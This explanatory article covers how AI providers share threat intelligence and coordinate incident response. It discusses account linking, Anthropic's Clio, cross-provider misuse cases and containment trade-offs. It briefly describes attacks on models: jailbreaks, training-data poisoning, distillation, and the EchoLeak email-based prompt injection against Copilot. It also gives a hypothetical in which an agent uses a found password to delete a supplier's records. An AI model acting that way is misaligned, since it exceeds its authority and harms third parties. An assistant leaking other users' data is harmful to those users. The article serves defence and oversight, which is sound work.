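# How AI providers share threat intelligence and coordinate responses to safety incidents

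## What does it mean for AI companies to share threats and respond together?

AI companies share threats when they tell competitors, governments and affected customers about people who misuse or attack AI systems, or about failures of the systems themselves. This can be as informal as an engineer sending a list of suspicious web addresses to an engineer at another company, or as formal as a notice required by law. In a coordinated response, several companies work together to contain an incident, repair the damage and restore service. Most of the methods come from cybersecurity, where companies have exchanged threat information for decades, and the people designing the AI version also look to aviation and nuclear power.

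AI companies have a practical reason to share information about threats. A fraudster banned by one company can open an account with a rival the same afternoon, and the rival won't know about the ban. Even when only one model is involved, several companies may stand between the user and the model's developer, each holding a different part of the record of the user's activity.

Two terms keep these companies apart. A provider is a company that runs an AI model for others to use, whether it built the model or resells access to it. A tenant is one customer of a shared service, whose data and use the provider keeps separate from those of its other customers. (Cloud companies' own documents often use "model provider" for the company that built the model. Here that company is the developer.)

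### Who sees what along the chain

Suppose a bookkeeper at a bakery asks the assistant in her accounting software a question about payroll. She is the end user, and the small firm that sells the software is the business customer. The firm has no model of its own, so it rents one through Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), resells models from many developers. The firm's server forwards her question to Bedrock under the firm's account, AWS runs the model, and the answer returns the same way.

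The developer takes no part in any of this. When a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the software into accounts that its own Bedrock staff operate. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it cannot see the logs, the questions or the answers. Microsoft similarly promises that prompts to the OpenAI models it hosts on its Azure cloud do not reach OpenAI.

Microsoft also sells Anthropic's Claude models, but under a different arrangement. Anthropic runs the model and processes the data itself, while customers sign in and pay through Azure, according to both Microsoft and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. So the developers of two models in the same online catalogue can end up with quite different records. The table shows what happens to the bookkeeper's question under each arrangement.

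| Link in the chain | Prompt and answer | Identity | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user | Her own | Her own | Pays the software firm |
| Business customer | Everything its users type into its product | Whatever it asks of users at sign-up | Sees its users' payments and pays the next link |
| Cloud that hosts the model (AWS; Microsoft for OpenAI's models) | Processes all of it; staff may read some that automated checks flag | The software firm's account, and the bookkeeper only if the prompt names her | Bills the software firm |
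| Developer of a model that the cloud hosts | None | None from the logs, though it may know some businesses from other dealings | The software firm pays the cloud |
| Developer that runs its model inside a cloud's catalogue (Claude on Azure) | Processes all of it | Microsoft handles sign-in; the developer may still learn the firm's name | Microsoft handles billing |
| Developer that sells directly to the software firm | Processes all of it | The firm's account, plus a code for each end user if the firm sends one | Bills the software firm |
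| Developer whose own app the bookkeeper uses | Processes all of it | Name, email address, phone number | Her payment details |

The last row is the only one in which a single company holds everything. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists names, email addresses, phone numbers, payment information and prompts among the data the company may collect from people who use its services directly.

The code for each end user partly solves this problem. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that businesses attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a string that stays the same for one user and that the business makes by hashing (scrambling irreversibly) a username or email address. OpenAI can then tell one of the software firm's users from another without learning who they are. Sending the codes is optional, but under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a business that sends none can lose access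 to certain models for all its users if suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the business sends codes, OpenAI may instead cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Some businesses also reach models through another intermediary, and Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how that company's gateway passes the same kind of code on to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

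In June 2026, a public dispute arose over how much the developer should see. Anthropic required customers using two new models on Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to let it collect their prompts and the models' answers, keep them for 30 days, and have people review some of them. Anthropic said it needed the data to catch new kinds of attack, including jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its developer's safety limits), as InfoQ reported in *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, replied that Bedrock's whole value had been that AWS was a neutral party between businesses and developers. Users with health data asked whether they could lawfully send it to Anthropic.

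According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock no longer sends customer content to developers, and AWS staff carry out any human review that a developer insists on. Under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, and for most OpenAI models only the traffic that automated checks flag. When AWS suspects a violation, it emails the address on the account, which in the bakery's case belongs to the software firm. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a plan to keep the monitoring data in storage that the customer controls. These arrangements protect the tenant's confidentiality, but they also keep the raw evidence of misuse from the people who know the model best.

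### What one company can pass to another

Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking or misusing systems, how they do it, and how to recognise them. In an invented example, someone opens forty accounts directly with an AI provider over one weekend and uses each to request a short text message saying that a parcel is waiting and a small fee is due. The provider's staff notice, close the accounts, and consider what to tell a competitor.

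They have some indicators, meaning specific signs that another company can search for. Thirty-one of the accounts paid with one of two prepaid cards, and every message contains the same web address. A competitor can check its own records for these within minutes. But indicators go out of date quickly, because a new web address costs a few dollars. Some also match innocent people, because a whole student residence may share one network address. A recipient can also search only the data it holds. A developer whose model runs on another company's cloud has no prompts to search for the web address, and a cloud provider that stores nothing can check only new requests.

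The staff also know that the accounts appeared minutes apart, that each asked for the same notice in a different language, and that each stopped after about six versions. A competitor's engineers can turn that description into a detection rule and find accounts that share no card, address or name with the original forty. This takes more work, and the rule will also catch innocent users, since a real courier company translating its delivery notices looks much the same. Somebody has to review the flagged accounts before closing any of them.

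Finally, companies can share attribution, a judgement about who is responsible. For example, if a phone number from a sign-up form also appears in court papers about an earlier fraud, staff might conclude with moderate confidence that the same group is responsible. This helps a competitor decide how seriously to take the matter, what the group is likely to try after a ban, and whether police already have a case open, though it doesn't help find accounts. Attribution is also the most dangerous thing to get wrong, because a mistake means accusing the wrong people. A careful sender states its confidence and evidence so that the recipient doesn't treat a guess as a finding.

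### Sharing, reporting and responding

People in the field often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit, tried to distinguish them. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information with one another. The FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* compares the three activities in four respects.

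| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once somebody has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
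| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

In the parcel fraud, the provider responds when it closes the forty accounts and warns any customers whose cards the group had used. It shares information when it sends the pattern to a competitor. It reports only if it formally notifies an authority that the event met that authority's criteria, and a small fraud like this may well not meet them. Contact with a government can also be information sharing. For example, a developer that informally briefs an agency about a worrying ability in an unreleased model is sharing information, because no incident has occurred.

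The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) argues, as its main practical point, that near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, suit voluntary sharing better than mandatory reporting, because broad reporting duties make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. It also warns against sharing schemes in which taking part triggers a duty to report, since companies would then share less with each other. In its slides of the same title (2026), presented at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST, the FMF adds that it has no part in mandatory reporting.

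The FMF has a stake in this argument, because its members would have to file the reports and a narrow definition of a reportable event saves them work and embarrassment. Still, it is plausible that companies would send fewer confidential warnings if they expected them to lead to a regulator's inquiry. But if companies share near misses only voluntarily, an authority learns of one only when a company chooses to mention it, and the FMF gives no figures on how often companies do.

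### Three kinds of incident

What a company should share, and with whom, depends a good deal on who caused the trouble.

**Misuse by a customer.** The customer deliberately uses the model to cause harm, as in the parcel fraud. The provider can act on its own by withdrawing access, as OpenAI says it does when it detects people trying to use its tools to plan violence. A warning to other companies is mostly about the customer, because the customer will probably go to them next.

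**An attack on a provider or its model** makes the provider a victim. An intruder might get into a developer's storage and copy the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Somebody might also plant misleading text where a developer will collect training data, hoping to corrupt the next model. The useful warning describes the weakness, since competitors may have the same one. Misuse and attack can look identical at first. If a thief steals a customer's access key and uses it to write fraudulent messages, the requests arrive under the customer's name and on its bill, so the customer appears dishonest. Cancelling the stolen key and issuing a new one solves the problem with much less damage than closing the account, which would punish the victim of the theft.

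An incident can also start with an AI agent, a model that uses tools such as code or websites to act over many steps, doing something nobody asked for. Suppose a retailer asks an agent to clear old files out of its storage. The agent finds a supplier's password in one of the files, logs in to the supplier's system and deletes order records there. The retailer did not ask for this and no outsider attacked anybody, so there is nobody to ban. Withdrawing the retailer's access would leave the same model running for every other customer. Other companies need to know what the model did and under what circumstances, which is recorded in the log of the agent's steps. If a cloud company hosts the model, the retailer and the cloud company may have the log while the developer, the only party able to retrain the model, has none of it.

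The FMF's agreement sorts information into vulnerabilities, threats, and "capabilities of concern", which include a model's capacity to act autonomously. These categories fit attacks well but are less suited to the agent's case, because a capability is something a model could do, whereas the loss of the supplier's records has already happened.

### The 2023 commitments and how companies scored

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI publicly made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. In the second, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to "work toward" sharing information among companies and governments about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to bypass safeguards. They also agreed to establish or join a forum for this purpose. The text does not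 mention incidents or set a deadline or penalty.

On July 26, 2023, four of the seven companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced the FMF in a joint text, published in Google's *Frontier Model Forum* and in a release from Anthropic (2023). The text listed information sharing among companies and governments as one of three areas of work for the first year. Membership was open to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, so a company that only resells other people's models did not qualify. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. By then, eight more companies had signed the government's voluntary commitments, which again included sharing information on attempts to circumvent safeguards, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).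 Apple signed the commitments in July 2024.

Nobody in government checked whether the companies kept these promises, but outside researchers tried to. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no tests drawn from the eight commitments, using evidence each company had itself published up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%.

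Four of the tests concern information sharing. All 16 companies passed the one for joining a forum, because all had joined a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shares information about risks, and nine showed evidence of sharing information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed evidence of sharing non-public information with government, through agreements that gave the Institute access to their models. The average pass rate on the last three tests was 37.5%.

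Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had a mean overall score of 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. On information sharing, the gap partly reflects how companies were scored, since FMF membership was the main evidence for the risk-sharing test. Wang and colleagues also point out that companies with very different roles were given the same commitments, and they recommend that future commitments name the layer of the supply chain to which they apply. For example, a cloud provider that processes every prompt has very different information to share about misuse than a developer that receives none.

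A zero on one of these tests means that the researchers found no public evidence, but the company may still have shared information. The companies had not promised to publish what they shared, and a confidential warning between two security teams is meant to leave no public trace. The scoring also took judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The evidence ends three months before the FMF's members signed their agreement in March 2025, so the scores can't be used to judge whether that agreement changed what companies share.

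## How much of a threat can one AI company see on its own?

A provider can compare all the accounts on its own service but not those on other services. People who run covert propaganda ask models to plan campaigns and draft posts, so a provider may find an operation before the public sees any of it. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes several such cases. Some users also reveal more than they need to. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the accounts behind one influence operation asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, and OpenAI learned from them what precautions the group took. Once propaganda posts leave the service, though, the provider's staff depend on journalists, researchers and social media companies to find out what happened to them.

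### Linking accounts

One actor may hold dozens of accounts that each look like a separate customer. A person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news in Bengali. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three campaigns to train rival models on Claude's answers together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

A provider links accounts by looking for matching details recorded at sign-up or during use. A shared payment card is strong evidence, because unrelated people seldom pay with the same card. A shared device is fairly strong evidence, since its combination of hardware, software and settings can be distinctive. A shared network address is weaker evidence, because unrelated people may use the same one, as in a student residence. Staff can also look for accounts that send nearly the same text in the same order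 at the same intervals.

These links form chains. If accounts A and B share a card, and B and C share a device, all three fall into one group even though A and C have nothing in common. An investigator can follow such a chain from one bad account to forty, but one weak link can also join two groups of unrelated accounts by mistake. A sensible system therefore gives more weight to rare details than to common ones.

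In a case involving a Chinese contractor that compiled briefings on dissidents, Anthropic found a second cluster of accounts on the same infrastructure and concluded with high confidence that one actor ran both clusters. In another case, an account had drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic traced the account to network addresses that a banned account farm had also used.

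That account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. So one account can serve many people, one person can run many accounts, and a shared network address may show only that two strangers bought access from the same reseller. Similar requests are also becoming weaker evidence that two accounts belong to the same actor, because both may be running the same program. Anthropic writes that the methods of a suspected state espionage campaign it exposed in November 2025 have since spread to every class of actor it investigates, helped by attack software that anyone can download.

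Linking accounts by payment card or name doesn't work when an attacker uses stolen access keys, because those details belong to the victim. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used keys stolen from Anthropic's customers to attack European political parties and media, and the activist's requests were mixed with the customers' own. In such a case, an investigator has to notice that the account's activity no longer fits its owner's business.

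Even a single account can be hard to judge if its owner spreads a harmful project over many conversations that each look innocent. *Magnet* (2026) proposes adding up what a user has obtained from a model across conversations and paying less attention to what the user claims to want. It criticises an earlier method that summarises a user's history before judging it, arguing that a few suspicious items disappear among the ordinary ones. However, Magnet follows a single user ID and leaves the problem of people who divide the work among several accounts to future research.

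### Finding patterns without reading every conversation

Linking starts from a detail that somebody already finds suspicious. Anthropic's tool Clio can start from nothing in particular. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, arranged so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the ones that lie close together.
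3. A model reads a sample from each group and gives the group a title and a summary.
4. Clio sorts the groups into broader categories, which an analyst can browse like a map.

The team tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it categorized 94% correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. For ordinary research, Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information. *Clio* reports that an audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final groups, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since challenged that protection.

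Anthropic switches off both of those filters when it uses Clio to look for misuse, because it needs to find the accounts. A small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual users, and designated reviewers then read the conversations in a suspicious group. In one group, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam network, so the company removed them. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that used an identical prompt for sexual role-play, and several accounts that resold access to Claude. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it caught several attempts that a search for matching text would have missed.

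Clio finds only patterns that many conversations share. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for detecting a single case of extreme misuse, which is what people worry about most. They treat its groups of conversations as leads, and Anthropic doesn't ban anyone because of a group alone, since the group may well include innocent users.

### Where the view stops

Some businesses have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider stores neither their prompts nor the model's answers. An automatic filter can still check each request as it passes, but investigators have nothing to read afterwards, and Clio excludes these accounts.

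In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make the chikungunya virus, which causes weeks of fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that used a zero-retention service and served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Much of what Anthropic reports about the platform seems to come from its developers' use of Claude through accounts outside that service. If they had avoided those accounts, Anthropic might have known little beyond the blocked request. Anthropic now argues that providers can offer advanced biological capabilities safely only if they verify users and keep some data.

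Models resold through cloud providers leave a similar gap, because a developer without logs cannot link accounts or run a tool like Clio. An actor who uses the same model both directly and through a cloud provider looks like two unrelated customers, one at each company.

An open-weight model may have no provider. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately, without signing up or leaving an outside log, and nobody can withdraw their access. Someone can also divide harmful work among models that are each safe alone, so each company involved may see only an acceptable request.

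### Actors who use several providers

Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed in October 2025 that an actor it had disrupted was the same one Anthropic had recently described in a threat report. The same batch of cases included Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to refine a phishing system they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes the return of a probably Russian influence operation, which used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video model. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) concluded more generally that threat activity is seldom confined to one platform and not always confined to one AI model.

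Sometimes one company finds a threat actor because another company tips it off. After OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its platform, Anthropic searched for coordinated fake accounts in Kenya. It found an account that had been producing political posts in batches of exactly fifty, written to look like the opinions of ordinary Kenyans.

Each provider may see little of an operation that uses several companies' models. In two weeks of April 2026, a Chinese studio with a network of more than twenty dating apps used over 4,700 invented personas to talk to at least 25,000 people who thought the personas were human. Claude wrote the personas' messages. Another company's model scored faces for attractiveness and suggested replies for the real people the studio had mixed in with the personas. An image model made the profile pictures. Each exchange Claude handled looked like ordinary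 role-play, and the company whose model scored the faces had even less evidence of the deception. Anthropic gave the other companies the details relevant to them.

In the chikungunya case, the platform's developers had built it to send a competitor's model some requests that Claude would refuse, so the competitor received the most worrying questions without knowing that Claude had already refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with governments. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using subscriptions under new identities.

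Google has a somewhat wider view than its rivals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on activity in Google's own Gemini models and on the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for the victims. Mandiant's investigators may find traces in a victim's network of an attack that used another developer's model. A later Google report, listed in Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence*, covers misuse of both Gemini and non-Google tools.

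### What the reports leave out

These cases show that some actors use several providers, but not how many do. Anthropic says that it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical misuse. Even a larger sample, such as the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and later analysed, includes only misuse that the company detected.

Actors who use several providers are particularly hard to count, because no one notices the overlap until someone compares information across companies. Anthropic might never have looked at the Kenyan account without OpenAI's tip. If companies share more information, their reports will include more of these actors, even if the true number stays the same.

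Some AI companies don't publish reports on misuse of their models. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, listed misuse reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It found none from Meta about Meta's frontier models, and xAI had not said whether it would publish any. If someone misusing ChatGPT switched to xAI's Grok, OpenAI would probably report the case as a success, even if the misuse continued.

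### Four providers, one actor

Companies might still want to share because one provider's detection could help the others close the same actor's accounts. Suppose an actor has one account at each of four providers, and each provider detects its account with probability 0.3. The reports give no detection rate, so this number is invented. If the providers detect independently and share nothing, the probability that all four accounts are closed is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If one detection closes all four, the probability is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

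The chance that at least one provider catches the actor is 76% with or without sharing. Without sharing, a provider that catches the actor closes one account, and the actor carries on with the others. Sharing can lead all four providers to close the actor's accounts, but one provider's mistaken flag could also make an innocent customer lose four accounts.

Detections are probably not independent, because providers look for similar signs and someone careful enough to escape one is likely to escape the rest. Suppose that half of all actors are careless, with a 0.55 chance of detection at each provider, and half are careful, with a 0.05 chance. The average is still 0.3, but sharing would close all four accounts in only 57% of cases, or 96% for careless actors and 19% for careful ones. If every provider caught exactly the same people, sharing would add nothing. The estimate can also be too low.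 In the dating-app case, the providers had very different chances of noticing the fraud. With chances of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which also average 0.3, sharing would close all four accounts about 80% of the time.

The actor may also use a different name, card and device at each provider. Let *m* be the probability that a provider that missed the account recognises it from another provider's warning. Once a warning exists, each account closes with probability 0.3 + 0.7*m*. The probability that all four close is (0.3 + 0.7*m*)⁴ − (0.7*m*)⁴, where the subtracted term removes the case in which no provider detects anything and so none sends a warning. If *m* is one half, this is about 16%.

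| Assumptions | All four close, no sharing | All four close, with sharing | Average accounts closed, with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent detection, same identity everywhere | 0.8% | 76% | 3.0 |
| Half the actors careless, half careful | 4.6% | 57% | 2.3 |
| Every provider catches the same actors | 30% | 30% | 1.2 |
| Independent detection, warnings match half the time | 0.8% | 16% | 2.1 |
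| Careless and careful actors, warnings match half the time | 4.6% | 19% | 1.7 |

Without sharing, the average is 1.2 accounts in every row. The 76% figure is fragile, but sharing still closes noticeably more accounts unless the providers all catch the same people or the warnings match nobody. Most of the gain depends on *m*, which is a reason to send descriptions of behaviour along with card numbers and addresses. The table also leaves out time. An actor who can open a new account within days, as the chikungunya platform's operator did, loses only those days and the cost of the new identity.

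### Do banned actors just move to open-weight models?

If banned users switch to models they run themselves, sharing threat intelligence would mostly make them disappear from providers' view sooner. The best evidence for this objection comes from Mali, where a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on models hosted on the customer's premises, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant interrupted his design work but did not affect the platform. A Chinese military researcher who was writing software for suppressing air defences also ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude.

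Yet many actors in the same report went to a lot of trouble to keep using closed models. The chikungunya platform's operator came back under new identities. Criminals stole customers' keys, and one group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, seeking access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. They would hardly have bothered if a model they could download for free did the same work. Some did switch models, but to closed ones with weaker safeguards. Staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu, who were trying to copy the hacking skills of American models, gave up on Anthropic's best-protected model and switched to an older Claude and to the leading model of another American company, which could have benefited from a warning.

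This evidence is biased, because an actor who left for a private machine and stayed there would not appear in anybody's report. How much an actor loses by moving also depends on the task. An open-weight model is probably good enough for writing scam messages or translating propaganda, so banning someone who does that work does little more than inconvenience them. For harder work, the actor can lose useful help. Anthropic's filters confined a bird flu researcher to its weakest models, and the company estimates that the help he or she got was mainly clerical and far below what a stronger model would have given. Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, and the case involved weaker closed models, but moving to a weaker open model would presumably cause a similar loss. This loss will shrink as open models improve.

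A ban can also leave the provider with less information. Anthropic learned more about the chikungunya research from what the platform's operator did after returning, and found signs that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. It would have learned none of this if the operator had moved to a private machine.

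## How does a company respond when one incident affects many customers?

Suppose a travel agency runs a booking assistant on a provider's model, and a clerk notices that the assistant has told a stranger where two other customers are staying and on which dates. The stranger had found a way of asking that made the assistant give out other people's bookings, without breaking into the agency's systems. Thousands of the provider's other customers run assistants on the same model, and the method probably works on those too, so the provider has to treat the clerk's complaint as a possible incident for all of them.

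The standard guide to incident response comes from NIST. Its 2012 edition described a cycle of preparation, detection, containment and review, which a separate team usually completed in a day or two. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) adapted that cycle for AI developers in *Deployment corrections* because they had found very little public work on what to do about a dangerous model after its release. According to the edition that has since replaced NIST's 2012 guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), recovery now often takes weeks or months, and organisations should often share lessons as soon as they learn them. The new guide leaves detailed instructions to each organisation because those details change too fast for a single document.

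### Confirming the report and searching other tenants

An analyst on duty at the provider decides whether the clerk's report describes a real incident. The analyst reads the logged conversation and tries the same kind of request on a test copy of the assistant, which might take a few hours. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish real incidents from false alarms and from harmless activity that looks like an attack, such as a security test the agency ordered. If the agency has a zero data retention contract, the analyst has no log and depends on whatever the clerk saved.

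Strangers may go on collecting bookings during the checks. The agency can limit the damage by cutting off its assistant's access to bookings, even before the provider has confirmed anything. This inconveniences only the agency's own customers.

Then the provider looks for the same method elsewhere. Nelson and colleagues recommend searching likely targets as well as known ones, and warn that an incident can otherwise continue unnoticed indefinitely on targets nobody checked. A search for matching text takes minutes, while finding reworded versions may take days and requires people to read conversations. Somebody responsible for privacy should decide how much the investigators running the search may read, since nearly all the conversations come from people who did nothing wrong.

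If the search finds that someone tried the method at eleven other tenants, and that the assistants at four of them gave out records, the provider may not be free to tell all twelve what happened. Nelson and colleagues advise customers to specify in the contract whether a service provider may share cleaned-up information about an incident with its other customers. Without such a clause, the provider's lawyers may prefer that it protect all its customers but tell them little about the incident.

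### Choosing how to contain it

The times and decision-makers in this table are rough estimates, since companies seldom publish their own.

| Measure | What it stops | Time to take effect | Who would usually decide | Cost to innocent customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban an account | One account, until its owner opens another | Minutes | An investigator | Total, if several people share the account or a thief is using it |
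| Revoke a key | Anyone using that key | Minutes | The customer or the provider's security staff | The customer's software stops until staff install a new key |
| Limit the number of requests | Large-scale use, but not single requests | Minutes | The person leading the response | Heavy users wait |
| Update a filter for everyone | The method, wherever the filter recognises it | Hours to days, with testing | Safety engineers and their manager | Some ordinary requests fail at every tenant |
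| Withdraw a feature | Everything that needs the feature | Hours | Senior product and security managers | Every product that uses it loses a function |
| Withdraw a model | All use of that model | Hours | The company's leadership | Every customer must switch or stop |

Banning the travel agency's account would punish the victim, because the stranger is the agency's user and has no account with the provider. If the agency attaches a code identifying each end user, the provider can block that one person, but by then others may know the method.

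Revoking the agency's key would not help either, because nobody stole it. When a key has been stolen, revoking it quickly matters a good deal. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a case in which criminals used a company's stolen AI key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

The remaining option is a filter, which wrongly blocks more ordinary requests the more of them it checks. In an invented example, a provider receives 10 million requests a day, 200 of which use the method. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks one ordinary request in a thousand would stop 180 bad requests and about 10,000 ordinary ones, so about 98% of the requests it blocked would be harmless. But the method only works on assistants that can look up customer records. If those assistants account for 2% of traffic, the provider can apply the filter to them alone and wrongly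 block about 200 requests, with no loss of protection. The provider has to know which customers run these assistants, though, and someone may later adapt the method to other assistants.

Switching off record lookup altogether would stop the leak, but it would also prevent every genuine traveller from asking when their flight leaves. Nelson and colleagues suggest classifying containment measures by how long they should last, for example a few hours, two weeks or permanently. Here the provider might switch off lookup for the twelve known tenants on Monday afternoon, replace that with the filter on Wednesday, and take longer to develop a permanent fix.

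Withdrawing a whole model is rare and gets harder as more businesses depend on it. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that few products depended on either one yet. They expect companies to hesitate more in future, partly because customers may leave for a competitor and never return. In some industries, a sudden withdrawal could cause deaths.

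The paper proposes agreeing on fallbacks in advance. A customer in emergency services might keep its access while others lose theirs, or it might switch to an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The contract would state that the developer may impose such restrictions. But attackers could take over the exempt accounts, and in one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a developer decides to cut off everyone for that reason.

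Who can order a stop also matters. Toyota let any production line worker halt the line by pulling a cord, and O'Brien and colleagues mention that Amazon gives customer service staff a similar power to pull a product from sale. They leave the division of authority to each developer. Wider authority should make necessary stops quicker, but it will also produce more unnecessary ones, which are expensive for a model with thousands of business customers. A sensible compromise would let junior staff take measures that affect one tenant and reserve feature and model withdrawals for senior staff who are reachable at night.

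### Why one repair reaches every tenant

The model and its filters run on the provider's computers, so when engineers replace a filter, the new version applies to every customer's next request. Careful engineers release the change to a small share of traffic first, in case it has a fault. By contrast, a maker of software that customers install on their own machines has to persuade each of them to install the patch, and some never do. But if a cloud company hosts its own copy of a model, the developer's fix doesn't protect customers there until the cloud company adopts it, and the fix never reaches weights that people have downloaded.

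In 2025, Microsoft repaired a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. Researchers at the security company Aim Security had found the flaw, which they named EchoLeak. It could let an outsider obtain a company's internal data by sending an employee an email, even if the employee didn't click on anything. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. In June 2025, it published the flaw in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and said that no customers had been affected. According to the researchers, the repair was completed about five months after they reported the flaw.

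During those months Copilot's customers did not know about the flaw, so they could not decide whether to restrict the assistant. This was partly deliberate, because early publication would also have alerted attackers. Afterwards customers had to rely largely on Microsoft's word that nobody had used the flaw against them.

When a provider repairs a flaw centrally, it can often choose whether to disclose it, whereas customers who have to install a patch learn that there was a flaw. Cloud companies often stayed silent about central repairs in the past, but Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would publish critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers need to do nothing. In the travel case, a tenant may notice only that its assistant has started refusing some ordinary questions. It won't know how long the method worked before Monday, or whether the provider's staff read its conversations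 during the search.

### When the vendor cannot undo the damage

The breach at Salesloft, a company that sells software for sales teams, shows the limits of a central response. Salesloft owned Drift, an AI chat tool for business websites. Many customers had given Drift access tokens, which work like long-lasting passes, for the Salesforce databases where they kept records about their own customers. Thieves stole the tokens and copied data from those databases between August 8 and 18, 2025. Google's threat intelligence staff estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

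On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, which cut off the thieves at every customer at once. But the copied records contained passwords and access keys that people had typed into support requests, and only the customers could find and replace those. Salesloft also underestimated the damage at first, linking the problem only to the Salesforce connection, but on August 28 Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token connected to the tool as compromised. In early September Salesloft took Drift offline, so customers whose data the thieves had never touched also lost their chat tool.

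The harm in this breach spread because the chat tool held credentials for so many companies' records, as many AI products do, and not because a model misbehaved. Anthropic reports similar, more recent thefts, including one in which criminals breached a software company and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customer organisations.

### Who tells the end user

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was one of Drift's customers. It found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them. It also wrote to the customers whose support requests the thieves had copied, most of whom had probably never heard of Salesloft, Drift's owner.

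Data breach laws generally work in the same way, with each company telling the next one down. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that handles personal data on another's behalf must tell that company about a breach without undue delay. That company, which decides what the data is for, must tell the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. Most US state laws divide the duty similarly between the firm that stores the data and the firm that owns it. So the provider tells the travel agency, and the agency tells the two travellers.

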